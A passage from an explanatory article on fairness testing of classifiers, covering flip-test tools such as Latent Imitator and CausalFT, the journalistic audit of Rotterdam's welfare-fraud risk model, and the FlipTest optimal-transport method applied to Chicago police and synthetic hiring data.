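| Latent Imitator | 86,065 | 81.0% |

Across all experiments, Latent Imitator found 9.42 times as many failures as the other tools on average, and worked 8.71 times as fast. Its advantage in failures found was sometimes much smaller, as on a random forest trained on medical expenditure data, where it found 3,958 and SG found 3,865.

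The naturalness score averages two comparisons between the failing records and the real table, one of the distribution of each column and the other of the relationships between pairs of columns. A perfect match scores 100 per cent. Latent Imitator's reported gain of 19.65 per cent is a difference in percentage points from the average of the six other tools. Its gain over NeuronFair, the highest-scoring of the six, is about 12 points. Latent Imitator also did better on two other tests, one using a classifier trained to recognize generated records and the other measuring distance to the nearest real record.

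The failure counts don't measure how many people are affected. The German credit table that Xiao and colleagues used has 600 records, yet Latent Imitator found 261,504 failures for age in a network trained on it. Latent Imitator also deliberately searches for borderline cases, where changing a protected attribute is most likely to change the decision, so the failure rate among the records it generates would overstate the share of applicants affected.

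### Natural records with unnatural counterparts

Latent Imitator makes only the first record of each pair natural. Xiao and colleagues' definition of a failure requires two records that differ only in the protected attribute. The generator may produce a convincing record of a married man with "Husband" in the relationship column, but the tool then changes the sex to female and leaves "Husband" in place. When a pair fails, the algorithm saves only the first record, so the naturalness score doesn't cover the altered one.

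Scoring the counterparts too might not change much. The Adult table has 13 columns in this experiment, which form 78 pairs, and the pairs make up half the score. Even if the pair of sex and relationship were completely wrong, the total would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that the protected attributes are not significantly correlated with any other column, citing an average correlation of 0.09 among the Adult columns. But an average can be low even if one pair of columns is very strongly correlated. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, also assumes that values have an order, and relationship categories such as "wife" and "husband" have none. If a table codes 40 wives as 1, 80 husbands as 2 and 40 single women as 3, the code determines everyone's sex, but its rank correlation with sex is zero because the women are evenly split between the lowest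 and highest codes.

The same generator could produce natural counterparts, and it did something similar in a test on photographs. Xiao and colleagues fitted a second boundary in the latent space, between male and female faces, and reflected each point across it to get a face of the other sex. In an hour they found about 5,000 failures among 50,000 test cases for a smile-detection model, which tended to label women's faces as smiling. In a table of records, a reflection like this might change "Husband" to "Wife" along with the sex. But it might also change occupation or hours, and the auditor would have to decide which of these changes belong in the comparison. Chen and colleagues describe a similar criticism of the method for images, where hairstyle or make-up may change along with the attribute under test.

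An earlier tool, RULER, also relaxes the strict definition of a pair by letting unprotected columns change slightly when the protected attribute changes. That could work for hours or income, but a change from husband to wife is not slight.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the models fairer by retraining them on failing records. On the Adult table, retraining on Latent Imitator's records cut the share of original records that fail the flip test for race from 16.31 to 8.63 per cent. But the gap between racial groups in how often the model predicts a high income fell only from 0.09 to 0.08, as one would expect if most of the gap comes through proxies for race, which flipping race does not change.

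### Causal knowledge guides the search but not the pairs

CausalFT, Du and Chen's tool from October 2025, takes into account that sex is related to other columns. It estimates from the training data which columns the protected attribute directly affects, and picks the one with the largest estimated effect on the model's target. For sex in the Adult table, it picks the relationship column. A method based on correlation instead picks the class of employer, perhaps partly because it treats arbitrary category codes as quantities.

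CausalFT uses the link between the sex and relationship columns to find more failures, though an auditor could also use it to change "husband" to "wife" when changing a record's sex. CausalFT wraps around an existing tool such as ADF or NeuronFair and temporarily treats relationship as protected too, so that the two records in a pair can differ in both columns during the search. After the search, it again requires the records to differ only in sex. If a pair still differs in both columns, CausalFT looks in the test data for a record that matches one of the two in everything except sex, and discards the record if it finds no match.

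In one example from the Adult table, the search paired a separated man with an otherwise identical married woman, and the model gave them different results. Marital status could have caused the difference, so CausalFT replaced the man with a married man, and the results still differed. Both people in the final pair can be realistic only if no other column still lists the man as a wife.

Du and Chen tested the wrapper on eight tables, four models and six existing tools. With the wrapper, the tools found significantly more unfairness in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93 per cent). The results were more mixed for sex on the Adult table. On one of the neural networks, the share of generated records that failed rose for four tools and fell for EIDIG and ExpGA.

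CausalFT keeps each column within the range seen in the data, so an Adult record can't have an age below 17. But Du and Chen impose no rules on how the protected attribute combines with other columns, because such rules can discriminate too. They give the example of very talented students who graduate from university unusually young. A rule that no one of that age has a degree would exclude them from the test. The argument works well for rare people, but less well for records whose columns contradict each other.

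To keep the results practical, Du and Chen also require one record in each final pair to come from the test data. If the two records differ only in sex, the other is the test record with its sex flipped. An auditor could find every such pair without any search by flipping each test record once. For the Adult table, that would be about 13,600 flips, far fewer than the million cases that Xiao and colleagues allowed each tool.

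The reported counts don't fit this requirement. The German credit table has 1,000 records, of which 300 are test data, so with two sexes there can be at most 300 such pairs. But the existing tools, without the wrapper, produced an average of about 2,440 pairs for sex on one of the neural networks. The pairing in the experiments was probably looser than the description implies, so it is hard to say how realistic the extra failures were.

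### Fairness testing in one software company

These tools seem to have had little influence on everyday work, at least at the one company studied in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 22 people at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The interviewees worked on sign-language translation, models for the energy industry, language models in education and face recognition, so their answers may not apply to lenders or employers that use tabular data to score applicants.

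Most of the testing was improvised. The interviewees adjusted models repeatedly after feedback, altered or simulated data, and relied on general measures such as accuracy and precision. Several said they lacked suitable tools or metrics, or were under pressure to deliver quickly. Data scientists and programmers did most of the fairness checks, and professional testers had a limited role. The strategies that de Souza Santos and colleagues list do not include an automated search for flip-test failures.

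Some interviewees did create artificial test data, but for a different purpose from Latent Imitator's. One described using generative networks to produce records of people with characteristics missing from the original dataset. Another said the team had tried to build a database that reflected Brazil's ethnic diversity. Such records may be far from the training data but still describe people who will use the system. A generator trained only on the original table, as in Latent Imitator, would tend to leave these people out, and their absence would improve the naturalness score because the generated data would match the real data more closely.

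## The audit of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Some investigations only involved checking documents, but in others officials reportedly searched people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED tested the model and published their findings in March 2023.

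The model used 315 inputs per person, including age, sex, Dutch skills, past relationships and caseworkers' opinions. It put each record through 500 decision trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions, and combined the results into a risk score between 0 and 1. People whose scores were in the top tenth could be investigated.

The city gave the journalists the model and its source code but refused to release the training data. It sent a web page of charts instead, but the code behind the charts contained the training records, without names or postcodes. According to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the records described 12,707 people whom the city had previously investigated. They didn't show which of these people had broken the rules.

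### Two comparisons of men and women

The auditors' first test compared people as they were. Lighthouse Reports calls its standard statistical parity, which requires men and women to have the same chance of a high-risk score:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0),

where d = 1 means high risk and G is the group. The auditors set the cut-off at the score that a tenth of the training records exceed. If 17 per cent of a group exceeds it, the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.7.

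For the second test, they made two copies of the whole table, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. This is a flip test on every record at once. Lighthouse Reports calls the standard controlled statistical parity and adds a condition to the formula, that the other characteristics C are the same:

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c).

As written, the formula compares real men with real women who match them on everything else. With 314 other columns, there may be no such matches, so the auditors created one record in each pair by changing the sex column of the other. Half of the records in the second test therefore describe people who may not exist.

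| Characteristic | Real people compared | Every record changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman: difference in average score | 0.01 | almost 0.02 |
| Being a parent: over-representation among high scores | about 1.7 | 1.09 (one child) |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement: likelihood of a high score relative to those who have | almost 2 | more than 1.5 |

Both figures for women can be right. Let f(1, x) be the model's score for a record with the sex column set to female and f(0, x) its score for the same record set to male. The gap between real women and real men is then the sum of two parts:

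- the average of f(1, x) − f(0, x) over the women;
- the average of f(0, x) over the women, minus its average over the men.

The first part is the effect of the sex column. The second is the gap that would remain if the model scored everyone as a man, and it comes entirely from the other columns. In Rotterdam the first part was almost 0.02 and the total 0.01, so the second must have been about −0.01. (The split is approximate, because the auditors averaged the effect of the sex column over everyone and not only over the women.)

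Suppose a model adds 0.02 to every woman's score and 0.05 to the score of anyone who hasn't passed the language requirement, and that 20 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men haven't passed it. Changing a man's sex to female in the data raises his score by 0.02, but women score only 0.01 higher than men on average, because a smaller share of them get the language penalty. If 60 per cent of men hadn't passed, the average gap would disappear, though the model would still add 0.02 to every woman's score. Lighthouse Reports suggests that better Dutch among women might explain the pattern in Rotterdam.

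Parenthood itself had a modest effect on the score, but real parents were heavily over-represented because people with children are more likely to have other characteristics that raise it, such as a past relationship.

The two figures for parents are harder to compare than the figures for women. The 1.7 describes real parents, who may have several children, while the 1.09 comes from a copy of the table in which everyone has one child. Both figures also compare parents with the whole table, not with people without children. WIRED reports that real parents were a little more than twice as likely to be high-risk as people without children. Lighthouse Reports gives no matching figure for the copy in which nobody has children, so the effect of having one child could be larger or smaller than 9 per cent.

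For sex, it gives a factor of 0.90 for the copy in which everyone is a man and 1.13 for the copy in which everyone is a woman. About 9 per cent of the records exceeded the cut-off in the first copy and about 11.3 per cent in the second, which makes women 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. A difference of 0.02 in the average score can have this much effect because many people score close to the cut-off.

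The average may also combine larger effects in opposite directions. WIRED explains that if a tree splits on sex, it can send a man and a woman to different questions, so being male may raise some people's scores and lower others'. An average effect of 0.02 could mean that every score rises by 0.02, or that 60 per cent of scores rise by 0.08 and 40 per cent fall by 0.07. Since each person has a score in both copies, the auditors could have distinguished these cases by listing the individual differences.

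The first test checks whether the model flagged women more often than men, while the second checks whether it raises a person's score for being a woman. Which comparison the law requires is a separate question.

The first test uses only real people, but they are people the city had already investigated, some after anonymous tips and some in campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. The gap between men and women in this sample could therefore differ from the gap among all 30,000 recipients.

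### Changing linked columns together

The auditors could change sex by editing one column, but many other inputs depended on each other. One column recorded whether a person was a parent and another recorded the number of children. Changing only the first would create parents with no children, so the auditors changed the two together. They made one copy of the table in which nobody was a parent and everyone had zero children, another in which everyone was a parent with one child, another in which everyone was a parent with two, and so on.

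Lighthouse Reports calls these domain rules "business rules". The auditors found more than 130 of them by reading the city's source code and studying the training data. A rule is certain when the code shows that the city calculates one column from another, but a rule inferred only from the data may be broken by people who aren't in the table.

Some of the dependencies came from how the city prepared its data. It had split a single column for a person's district into nine yes-or-no columns, one per district. This is called one-hot encoding, because exactly one column should be "yes". Nine yes-or-no columns allow 512 combinations, but only nine are valid. The auditors therefore treated the nine columns as one variable and changed them together.

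A web project called *rotterdam risk scores* lets anyone run the real model, and its sample output shows what can happen without these rules. The person in the sample is listed as living in the districts of Charlois, Noord and Prins Alexander, and also outside Rotterdam. The column for a fourth district should be 0 or 1 but is above 1.5. The model still returns a score of 0.6661.

### How a Gaussian copula generates people

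The auditors also generated a table of synthetic people, to check that their results didn't depend on testing the model with its own training records. They used a Gaussian copula, which stores the distribution of each column separately from the correlations between columns.

1. Convert every column to normal scores by rank, as in restricted shuffling.
2. Measure the correlation between the normal scores of every pair of columns. With 315 columns there are 49,455 pairs.
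3. For each synthetic person, draw one random normal score per column in such a way that the scores have the measured correlations.
4. Convert each score back into a value that has the same rank in the original column.

Suppose the table has only two columns, age and days at the current address, and their normal scores have a correlation of 0.6. The program draws a score of 1.0 for age. It then calculates the address score by adding 0.6 times the age score to 0.8 times a new random number. If that number is −0.5, the address score is 0.2. The two scores correspond to the 84th and 58th percentiles. If the 84th percentile of age is 60 and the 58th percentile of the address column is 3,000 days, the synthetic person is 60 and has lived at the same address for 3,000 days.

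A yes-or-no column needs a cut-off. If half the people in the table are parents, every positive score becomes "parent" and every other score "not a parent".

Synthetic people can break a rule that links two columns unless the columns' scores are perfectly correlated. Suppose half the people have children, and the scores for the parent column and the number of children have a correlation of 0.9. The chance that one score is positive and the other negative is arccos(0.9)/π, or about 14 per cent, so about one synthetic person in seven would be recorded as a parent with no children or as a non-parent with at least one. Even at a correlation of 0.99, the figure would be 4.5 per cent.

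A generator therefore has to apply the rules separately. It can discard any generated person who breaks a rule and draw again, but this is slow when there are many rules. If each of 130 rules held in 95 per cent of draws, independently of the others, only about one draw in 800 would satisfy them all. Alternatively, the generator can produce one of the linked columns and calculate the other from it.

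The auditors built all their rules into the generator, but 137 of the rows it produced broke one of the rules, and the auditors discarded them. The remaining table had a quality score of 85.58 per cent for its resemblance to the training data. Lighthouse Reports says that the generator reproduced some patterns imperfectly, including correlations between pairs of columns, because the table has so many columns.

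The age column seems to have an error too. Versluis (2025), in *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined a synthetic table from the project with 12,645 rows. People aged 15 to 25 made up 1.1 per cent of it, or about 139 people, whereas the real training data contained 52 people under 27. A copula that copied the real age column exactly by rank would have produced about as many young people as the training data contained. Some programs instead fit a smooth curve to each column, which can put too many people in parts of the range where the real data has few.

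Most results were similar in the real and synthetic tables, but one changed direction. When the auditors compared synthetic men and women without altering their records, the men were slightly more likely to be flagged. When they changed only the sex column, women again scored clearly higher.

The earlier split of the gap into two parts suggests why. One part, the effect of the sex column, depends mainly on the model, which is the same in both cases. The other part depends on how sex correlates with the other columns, and the generator reproduced such correlations imperfectly. Here the comparison that used only realistic records was less reliable.

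The synthetic table also couldn't correct for the selection of people in the training data, because the generator learned from the same 12,707 people. The auditors changed the synthetic records in the same way as the real ones, so a realistic synthetic record could still have an unrealistic counterpart.

### Improbable people who break no rule

Domain rules exclude impossible records but not improbable ones. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that some of its altered records may combine unusual traits, such as an age above 60 and a young child. Such parents exist, so a rule excluding them would be wrong. But when an auditor changes every record in a table to describe a parent, the altered table may contain far more parents over 60 with young children than the city does.

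The ratio from the first section, p(a′ | x) / p(a | x), could measure how improbable the altered records are. An auditor could train a second model to predict parenthood from the other columns, then repeat the test using only people for whom having a child and not having one are both reasonably likely. If parents were over-represented by a factor of 1.3 in this group, the improbable records would have lowered the original estimate. If the factor stayed near 1.09, they would have affected it less.

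Rules are also limited because they can reveal a contradiction without showing how to resolve it. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists some of the model's inputs from a letter that a Rotterdam alderman published in August 2021. One is the mother's age at the birth of her first child, which the city calculates by subtracting the oldest child's age from the mother's. It ranks 16th in importance in the letter, just above the number of children.

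A woman of 50 whose oldest child is 20 was 30 when the child was born. An auditor who changes her age to 28 has three options.

| What the auditor does | Age at first birth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the column alone | 30 | she gives birth two years from now |
| Recalculates it and keeps the child's age | 8 | impossible |
| Makes the child younger as well | depends on the child's new age | plausible, but the auditor has to choose the age |

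The choice can affect the score. One tree shown in *rotterdam risk scores* splits on whether the person was younger than 17.5 at the birth of their first child, so values of 8 and 30 lead to different branches.

The age-at-first-birth column may also matter in the parenthood test. Versluis found no missing values in the synthetic table, so childless people presumably have a placeholder number in this column. Lighthouse Reports describes the test as changing the parent column and the number of children. If the test left the placeholder unchanged, any tree that used it would still group the new parents with childless people, and the factor of 1.09 might be too low.

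Age was by far the model's most important input. Changing it alone moved the average score between 0.45 and 0.559, and young people had the highest scores. But only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4 per cent, were under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. The model therefore relied heavily on extrapolation to score young people.

Young recipients nevertheless made up about 6.93 per cent of the city's welfare population, or roughly 2,000 people at any one time, and the model scored them too. A high score for a realistic 20-year-old is therefore a valid audit finding, even if the model had little data on people that age to learn from.

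The records in the age test are more doubtful, because the auditors created most of their 20-year-olds by changing the ages in older people's records. In Versluis's table, 65.1 per cent of people are between 45 and 65. If only the age is changed to 20, such a person's record may describe a 20-year-old with adult children or with a relationship that began before birth. Some of the 130 rules may have prevented this. A safer check would be to score the 52 real young people and then change their ages by only a few years.

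### Profiles imposed on every record

The model had 315 inputs, too many for the auditors to test every combination, so they built profiles, which they called archetypes, from their earlier results and from interviews with people the city had investigated. They gave every record in the training data a profile's characteristics, left the other columns unchanged and counted how many scores exceeded the cut-off.

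For the first profile, a mother with financial problems, the auditors changed every record to describe a woman with children, a two-year relationship and 500 days of financial difficulties. This combination produced the highest average score. These mothers were almost three times as likely to be flagged as men with the opposite characteristics. When the auditors also set every age to 28, more than 28 per cent of the records exceeded the cut-off, compared with 10 per cent in the original table.

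The effect of sex on the score depended slightly on whether a person had children. Changing sex from male to female raised the average score by 0.022 among people without children and by 0.018 among parents. Testing one characteristic at a time would miss this small difference.

The second profile was an Arabic-speaking migrant with poor Dutch who shared a home with three roommates in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70 per cent of residents have a migrant background. More than 16 per cent of the records exceeded the cut-off. When the auditors combined the profiles into a "migrant mother", the figure rose to more than 26 per cent, more than five times the figure for a copy of the records in which everyone was a single Dutch man.

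It would be easy to read this as saying that the model flags 26 per cent of migrant mothers. Let s be the columns in the profile and x the rest. The auditors calculated

Σ p(x) · h(s, x),

where h is 1 if the score exceeds the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't. The share of real migrant mothers whom the model flags is

Σ p(x | s) · h(s, x).

The first sum covers the housing, work history and contacts with the city of everyone, including older Dutch men, while the second covers only those of migrant mothers. The true share could be higher or lower than 26 per cent, depending on how migrant mothers' other characteristics differ from everyone else's.

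One check is to look at real people who fit the profile, but there may not be enough of them. Versluis searched a synthetic table for people who matched 13 of the project's archetypes and found very few matches for some of them. An auditor could loosen the profile until enough people matched, but would then be testing a less specific combination.

WIRED also presented results for individuals. It started with the record of a typical 30-year-old man and changed eight of the 315 inputs in steps to turn him into "Sara", a struggling single mother. On a list of 30,000 people ranked from lowest to highest risk, anyone above 27,000 was likely to face investigation.

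The city's full list wasn't available, so the auditors drew 30,000 random scores from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation that the city supplied. This makes it possible to convert places on the list back into changes in score, which are shown in the last column.

| Change to the record | Places moved | New position | Change in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
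| Typical man | – | 16,815 | – |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 | 0.41 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 | 0.22 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 | 0.45 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 | 0.48 |

Sex changes a person's rank the most and trouble paying bills changes it the least, even though trouble paying bills has the largest effect on the score. Many people in the middle of the ranking have similar scores, so a small change in score there moves someone past thousands of others, while the same change near the top moves them past far fewer. The size of each step may also depend on the order in which the characteristics are changed, because the effect of one varies with the others.

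For such individual profiles, the auditors started from a record with the most common value in every column, adjusted so that it broke no rules. Even this record may describe nobody. Suppose one person in a table of three has debts, another is ill and the third is homeless. The most common value in each column is "no", but nobody in the table has "no" in all three. With 315 columns, a record built this way almost certainly matches nobody in the city's data.

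### Limits of the audit and the city's response

The most important limitation Lighthouse Reports states is that it had no data on who had broken the rules. The auditors therefore couldn't tell whether the model wrongly flagged women or parents more often than others. Even with that data, the answer might have reflected where the city had previously looked for fraud.

Scores in the training data were also unusually high. About half the people in the data had broken the rules, compared with around 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. The cut-off for the top tenth was therefore higher than it would have been in the whole welfare population. Using an estimate of the real cut-off would have raised the share of "migrant mother" records flagged from 26 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. The ranking of the profiles is probably more reliable than the percentages.

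The audit covered only the version of the model that the city used in 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam retrained it every year, though 70 per cent of the variables were the same as in the version from 2017 and 2018.

The city had faced criticism before the audit. In April 2021, after a report by Rotterdam's Court of Audit, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop the risk profiling until it was clear whether and how it could be lawful. The city suspended the model later that year. According to WIRED, outside auditors had found that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them, and that some of its data might bias its results.

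Rotterdam's code included a test for whether the model over-represented people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city never ran it. The city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, told WIRED that it had run similar tests and found that some groups were over- or under-represented.

In its response to Lighthouse Reports, the city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model. It now considered the Dutch-language variables an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city said no such model could be completely free of bias, and declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

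Versluis later tried to make a similar model fairer by retraining it on synthetic data. One method identified 898 records that were far from the centre of the data, after allowing for correlations between columns, and gave them less weight. Versluis concludes that this reduced the over-representation of vulnerable groups, but some of the reported figures hardly changed. For the combined archetype, the excess share of high scores fell from 6.6 to 6.5 percentage points, and for migrants with poor Dutch it rose from 3.6 to 3.8. Giving unusual records less weight also means that unusual people, who may be the ones an auditor is worried about, have less influence on the model.

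Van Schie and colleagues object that audits like this one usually come too late, because they are difficult to carry out before a model is in use. They recommend reviewing the list of inputs in advance, in light of how welfare offices have treated women and migrants. Such a review needs no test records, realistic or not, but it can't measure how much an input changes anyone's score.

Their list marks sex as removed in 2021 but keeps the age at first birth, the number of children and the length of the current relationship. A model revised this way would pass every flip test for sex, even if it penalized mothers through the remaining columns.

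## FlipTest: pairing people across groups in police and hiring data

An auditor looking for proxies has to compare records that differ in more than the protected attribute. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) pairs each person in one group with a similar counterpart from the other group and compares the model's two outputs. The two records can differ in every column, so despite its name, the method isn't a plain flip test.

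### Three women and three men

FlipTest chooses the pairs by optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that goes back to a 1781 paper by Gaspard Monge on moving earth. It treats the two groups as distributions and matches their members so that the total difference between paired people is as small as possible.

Suppose three women have 2, 4 and 6 years of experience, three men have 4, 6 and 8, and an employer hires anyone with at least 5. We can pair each woman with a different man in six ways, including these three.

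| Pairs (woman–man) | Sum of squared differences | Sum of plain differences | Women whose result changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 | 12 | 6 | one (4 years) |
| 2–8, 4–4, 6–6 | 36 | 6 | one (2 years) |
| 2–6, 4–8, 6–4 | 36 | 10 | all three |

Squared distance selects the top row because it penalizes one large difference more than several small ones. Under plain distance, the top two rows tie. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) explains that with a single column, any strictly convex cost pairs people by rank. A cost is strictly convex if each extra year of difference adds more to it than the last.

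In the top row, the employer rejects the woman with four years of experience and hires her male counterpart, who has six. The employer also rejects a man with four years. So the changed result may reflect a difference in qualifications, and whether the result is unfair depends on why the women have less experience and whether the job requires that experience.

With several columns, there is no single ranking to follow. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using the heights and weights of 247 men and 260 women. The counterpart of a man of 190 cm and 80 kg is a woman of 177 cm and 59 kg, whereas changing only his sex would produce a woman of 190 cm, which is very unusual.

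### Flipsets and the transparency report

The flipset is the set of people whose result differs from their counterpart's. If an auditor maps women to men, the positive flipset contains the women the model accepts while rejecting their male counterparts, and the negative flipset contains the women it rejects while accepting their male counterparts.

When the groups are the same size and each man is the counterpart of exactly one woman,

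women accepted − men accepted = positive flipset − negative flipset.

The two flipsets are therefore equal in size if and only if the model accepts men and women at the same rate. In the example, the employer hires one woman and two men, so the difference is −1 in every row of the table. In the bottom row, the positive flipset contains one woman and the negative flipset contains two.

An auditor therefore doesn't need pairs to measure the gap between the groups. The pairs help identify who is on each side of the gap and detect differences that cancel out. Unlike the gap, though, these results depend on how the auditor chose the pairs.

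FlipTest also produces a transparency report, which ranks the columns by how much the people in a flipset differ from their counterparts. One ranking uses the average difference. The other uses the average sign of the difference, which is 1 or −1 if everyone differs in the same direction. For the woman with four years of experience, the average difference is −2 and the average sign is −1. The report describes the pairs and not the model's workings, so a column can rank highly even if the model never uses it.

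### Generating the counterparts

Calculating the pairs exactly is slow for large samples and gives no counterpart for anyone outside the sample. It is also unstable. When Black and colleagues held one record fixed and redrew the others 100 times, that record's exact counterpart varied much more than the approximate one they went on to use.

Their approximation is a generative adversarial network, the same type of model that Latent Imitator uses to create test records. Here the generator G starts from a real woman's record x and turns it into a man's. It learns by minimizing

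average of D(G(x)) + λ × average of c(x, G(x)).

D is the score from a second network, which is lower when the record looks more like a real man's. The cost c is the distance between the two records, and λ sets its weight. FlipTest calculates c by summing the differences across all columns and squaring the total. If the generator reproduced the men's distribution perfectly, the lowest possible value would give the optimal pairing.

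Black and colleagues checked their generator in several ways. For each column, they measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the real and generated records. To check correlations, they trained a regression on real records to predict each column from the others, then compared its errors on real and generated records. They also compared the average distance within the generator's pairs to the average distance in an exact pairing of 2,000 people.

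The results for their main experiment, on Chicago police data, are mixed. The largest gap was 0.025 for narcotics arrests and 0.054 for age, but 0.142 for the trend in a person's recent criminal activity. The regression's squared error for narcotics arrests differed by 0.298 between real and generated records, which is large for a column scaled to have a variance of 1. The generator apparently reproduced the number of narcotics arrests better than how that number relates to the rest of the record.

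The average transport cost was 1.64 for the generated pairs and 2.04 for the exact ones. No mapping that fully matches the target group's distribution can have a lower average cost than the optimal one, so either the generated counterparts may still be too similar to the original people, or the exact figure may be too high because it comes from a small sample.

### How many changes are noise?

Black and colleagues also ran a test in which nobody's result should have changed. They created two groups of 10,000 records with six columns. The model could use only three of the columns, which had the same distribution in both groups. The other three differed between the groups, so that the generator had something to change. To make errors more likely, they trained the model on random labels, which gave it a very irregular decision boundary.

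The flipsets contained 167 and 148 records. Black and colleagues describe each as about 3 per cent of the data, but their appendix shows that the percentages are shares of the roughly 5,300 records that the model classified as positive and the roughly 4,700 that it classified as negative. The flipsets are 1.7 and 1.5 per cent of all 10,000 records.

This gives a rough idea of the noise to expect, though a generator could do better or worse on real arrest records than on six columns of artificial data. The near-equal sizes are also informative, because if two groups have the same distribution, errors in the pairing should change results about equally often in each direction.

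### A planted bias in Chicago

The Chicago Strategic Subject List is a dataset of arrest records that the city used to estimate who was likely to be involved in a violent crime, as victim or perpetrator. It gives each person a risk score from 0 to 500. Black and colleagues used eight of its columns and treated scores above 345, about a tenth of all scores, as high risk.

Earlier work had found little bias in models trained on this data, so they planted some. Their model uses only age and narcotics arrests, both scaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and marks a person as high risk if

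−53 × age + 25 × narcotics arrests > 65.

Narcotics arrests are weakly correlated with race (0.12) and are arguably a poor predictor of violence. Suppose a Black man is one standard deviation younger than average and has 0.6 standard deviations more narcotics arrests than average. He scores 53 + 15 = 68, which is high risk. His white counterpart, who is the same age but only 0.2 standard deviations above average for narcotics arrests, scores 58, which is low risk.

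Black and colleagues mapped the Black subjects to white counterparts. In this experiment, positive means high risk, so the positive flipset contains the people at a disadvantage. The team then repeated the test separately for people below and above the cut-off on the city's own score.

| Black subjects tested | Model says high risk, but low for the counterpart | Model says low risk, but high for the counterpart |
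|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,290 of 3,683 (35%) | 4 of 37,877 (0.01%) |
| Low risk by the city's score | 499 of 5,002 (10%) | 0 |
| High risk by the city's score | 216 of 1,568 (14%) | 102 of 3,767 (2.7%) |

(The last two rows contain more people marked high risk than the first row does, so the counts can't be added together.)

The 1,290 people tended to be young and to have many narcotics arrests, and narcotics arrests ranked first in both lists in the transparency report. FlipTest thus found the planted bias in a model that would have passed any flip test for race.

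The imbalance is stronger evidence than the size of the flipset. The 1,290 people are 35 per cent of the Black subjects whom the model marked as high risk, but only 3.1 per cent of all Black subjects. That is about the same rate as in the noise test, which produced 315 changes among 10,000 records. But random errors wouldn't produce 1,290 changes in one direction and 4 in the other.

The size of the gap is less certain. Subtracting 4 from 1,290 and dividing by all 41,560 Black subjects gives a gap of 3.1 percentage points between them and their counterparts. Black and colleagues also trained a generator in the opposite direction, from white to Black subjects, and found flipsets of 815 and 3. If they tested all 16,465 white subjects in the data, these flipsets give a gap of 4.9 points. Exact pairings would give the same gap in both directions, so at least one generator must be inaccurate.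 Comparing the high-risk rates of the real Black and white subjects would give the gap without either generator.

A second planted bias shows how the transparency report can mislead. This model used age, narcotics arrests and the number of times a person had been the victim of a shooting or an assault. It marked 1,968 Black subjects as high risk but not their counterparts, and there were no cases of the reverse. The three columns the model used had the largest average differences, but the most consistent difference was in the trend in criminal activity, which the model did not use. The generator had also reproduced that column least accurately, so the difference may be partly an error in the counterparts.

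### Older Black subjects and younger white ones

The separate tests were meant to compare people with similar real risk, so that different base rates wouldn't explain the result. But the labels came from the city's scoring model and don't record whether anyone was later involved in a shooting. If the city's model was biased, the labels would have the same bias.

Among people with high city scores, the tested model classified 102 Black subjects as low risk and their white counterparts as high risk. Every one of these Black subjects was older than their counterpart, by 0.79 standard deviations on average, and the model gives younger people higher scores, so the difference does not show that the model favoured these Black subjects.

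The pairing caused this. Only 629 white subjects had high city scores, all of them quite young, compared with 5,335 Black subjects with a wider range of ages. Since the counterparts have to match the white group's distribution, some older Black subjects must get younger counterparts. A white person of the same age as these older subjects might also be low risk, in which case the 102 cases would be false alarms.

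The reverse mapping contradicts the original one here. If the groups were equal in size and the pairings exact, it would have found 216 white subjects at low risk whose Black counterparts were at high risk, and 102 the other way round. Instead it found 0 and 190. The groups are far from equal in size, but that can't explain why the main direction of the difference changed. Black and colleagues say they didn't expect a good mapping from so few white subjects, and describe the 102 cases as borderline significant. Those cases make up 2.7 per cent of those marked low risk, slightly below the level in the noise test.

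### Hair length and hiring

In another experiment, the model hired men and women at similar rates but still used hair length as a proxy for sex. The artificial data, which other researchers had designed, has two columns, one for work experience and one for hair length. The learning method tries to equalize hiring rates without using sex as an input. Since men in the data have more experience and shorter hair, it can do this by rewarding long hair.

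The model hired 30 per cent of 10,000 women and 27 per cent of 10,000 men. When Black and colleagues mapped the women to men, they found 1,215 women whom the model hired while rejecting their male counterparts, and 715 whom it rejected while hiring their counterparts. Together, these two groups make up 19 per cent of the women, about six times the share in the noise test.

The difference between these flipsets is 500, although hiring rates of 30 and 27 per cent imply only about 300. A generator trained in the opposite direction found flipsets of 1,075 and 774, which differ by 301. (The paper's table labels these the other way round, which wouldn't fit the hiring rates.)

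The model adds 1.4 points for each standard deviation of hair length and 1.2 for each standard deviation of experience. These weights, together with the transparency report, show why the results changed.

| Women compared with their counterparts | Effect of experience | Effect of hair length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 715 rejected, counterpart hired | −1.3 × 1.2 = −1.56 | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70 | −0.86 |
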